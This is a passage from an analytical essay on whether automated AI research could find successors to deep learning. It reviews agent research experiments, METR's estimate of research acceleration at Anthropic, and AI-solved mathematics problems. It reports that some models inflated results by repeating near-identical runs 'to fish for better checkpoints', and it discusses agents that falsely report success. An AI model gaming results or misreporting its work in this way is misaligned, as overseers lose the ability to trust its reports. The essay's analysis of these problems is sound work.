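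To see what happens without a score, Kirgis and colleagues took the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. They gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 for using the model, credits for chips and full access to the web. The papers' authors then graded the results as if they were conference submissions.

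The agents did all the engineering without help, and both papers failed clearly, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions close to those of the human authors, then rejected them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. Through dozens of revisions, the AI reviewers they consulted never recommended acceptance, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A repeat of one task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

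Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. But anonymous peer review would hardly have been more reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the accepted ones.

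Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested invention more directly. They chose a recent training technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Anthropic's Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, without internet access, to invent a training technique that beat a strong baseline. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training, and the method seems to have come from existing ones.

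Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical runs until chance produced a good score. Fable 5 described these runs in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but they still did not match its results, so carrying out a known idea was evidently difficult too.

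A test from November supports the same conclusion. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that five models fell short of the target on its set of 25 research tasks. Agents have 12 hours for each attempt and design their own experiments and measures of success.

These results support premise 5 less than they may seem to. SDPO improves the training of an existing kind of model, so it is incremental research. The agents therefore failed at something easier than finding a successor, which suggests that they weren't yet competent researchers but doesn't show what incremental research can find. The experiments also tested only a few attempts, while the case for abundance rests on thousands. If one attempt in a thousand produced a real advance, it would be unlikely to appear in either study.

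Somebody would then have to recognise that advance. Suppose that a thousand attempts yield one real advance, and that agents also report success in a tenth of the failures. The laboratory gets about 101 reports of success, only one of them true, and has to use compute and expert time to check them all. Honest reporting may therefore matter as much as better ideas. However, Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better on their test than models would have a year earlier, so results from mid-2026 could soon be out of date.

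### Faster research at Anthropic

AI has already made research faster inside at least one leading company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks of access to internal data and about 15 interviews, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

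Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check that figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

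Tadepalli thinks AI's share is below half. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments, and those chips then account for part of the acceleration. But AI is part of the reason the company buys the extra chips, so AI's share and the chips' share are hard to separate even in principle.

Cotra uses METR's result to estimate how much extra labour it takes to double the pace of progress. Overall capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so if only the algorithms sped up, they must have improved about 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so she puts the present figure at perhaps 10, close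 to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Greenblatt had predicted a smaller speed-up for the year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted that analysis as well.

None of this shows whether automated labour finds successors. The gains could come from hundreds of small improvements or from one new method, and the public evidence doesn't show which. If they are mostly incremental, they could even make progress stall sooner. Suppose deep learning can improve for ten more years at the old pace and a successor is eight years away, so the trend continues without a break. Automation then makes incremental work five times as fast but the search for a successor only twice as fast. The successor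 arrives after four years instead of eight, but deep learning runs out after two, so progress stops for two years.

### Targets fixed in advance

The results that count most against premise 5 come from mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). If all of them ran throughout, they used about a hundred years of agent time. Such work involves almost no waiting, so it is close to the ideal case for abundant labour. The agents' originality is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

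The Navier–Stokes proof wasn't an isolated success. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong author djbinder, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. Counterexamples, which a search might find without much new theory, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

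But for every one of these problems, success was defined before the agents started. A computer could check each step of a formal proof, and a wrong proof did little harm. A technological paradigm in Dosi's sense brings its own criteria for progress, so nobody can write them all down beforehand. The first EUV images were about five times too coarse by the standards of their day, and a turbojet would have been a poor engine for the slow aircraft of the 1920s. Agents rewarded for beating the existing technology on the existing measure would have discarded both. Current models are also poor at setting targets, judging by the evaluations that METR asked them to design.

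This contrast is less sharp for successors within computing. AlexNet won an existing contest, and the transformer beat its predecessors on a standard translation test. Someone could now set a similar target, such as finding a network whose loss falls faster with compute than the transformer's, measured at several small sizes. Another target could be reducing the number of examples a model needs to learn an unfamiliar skill, which is close to what Ilya Sutskever thinks is missing. Neither target requires a particular method, and automated researchers could work on both in parallel.

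Such tests are noisier than a proof checker, and the models that searched for lucky runs showed how agents can exploit the noise. The laboratory would need to repeat promising results on fresh data, which takes compute but little insight. Premise 5 therefore looks doubtful for a new sub-paradigm that runs on current chips and does better on an existing measure. It is much more plausible for a successor that needs new hardware, or whose advantage appears only on a measure nobody has thought to use.
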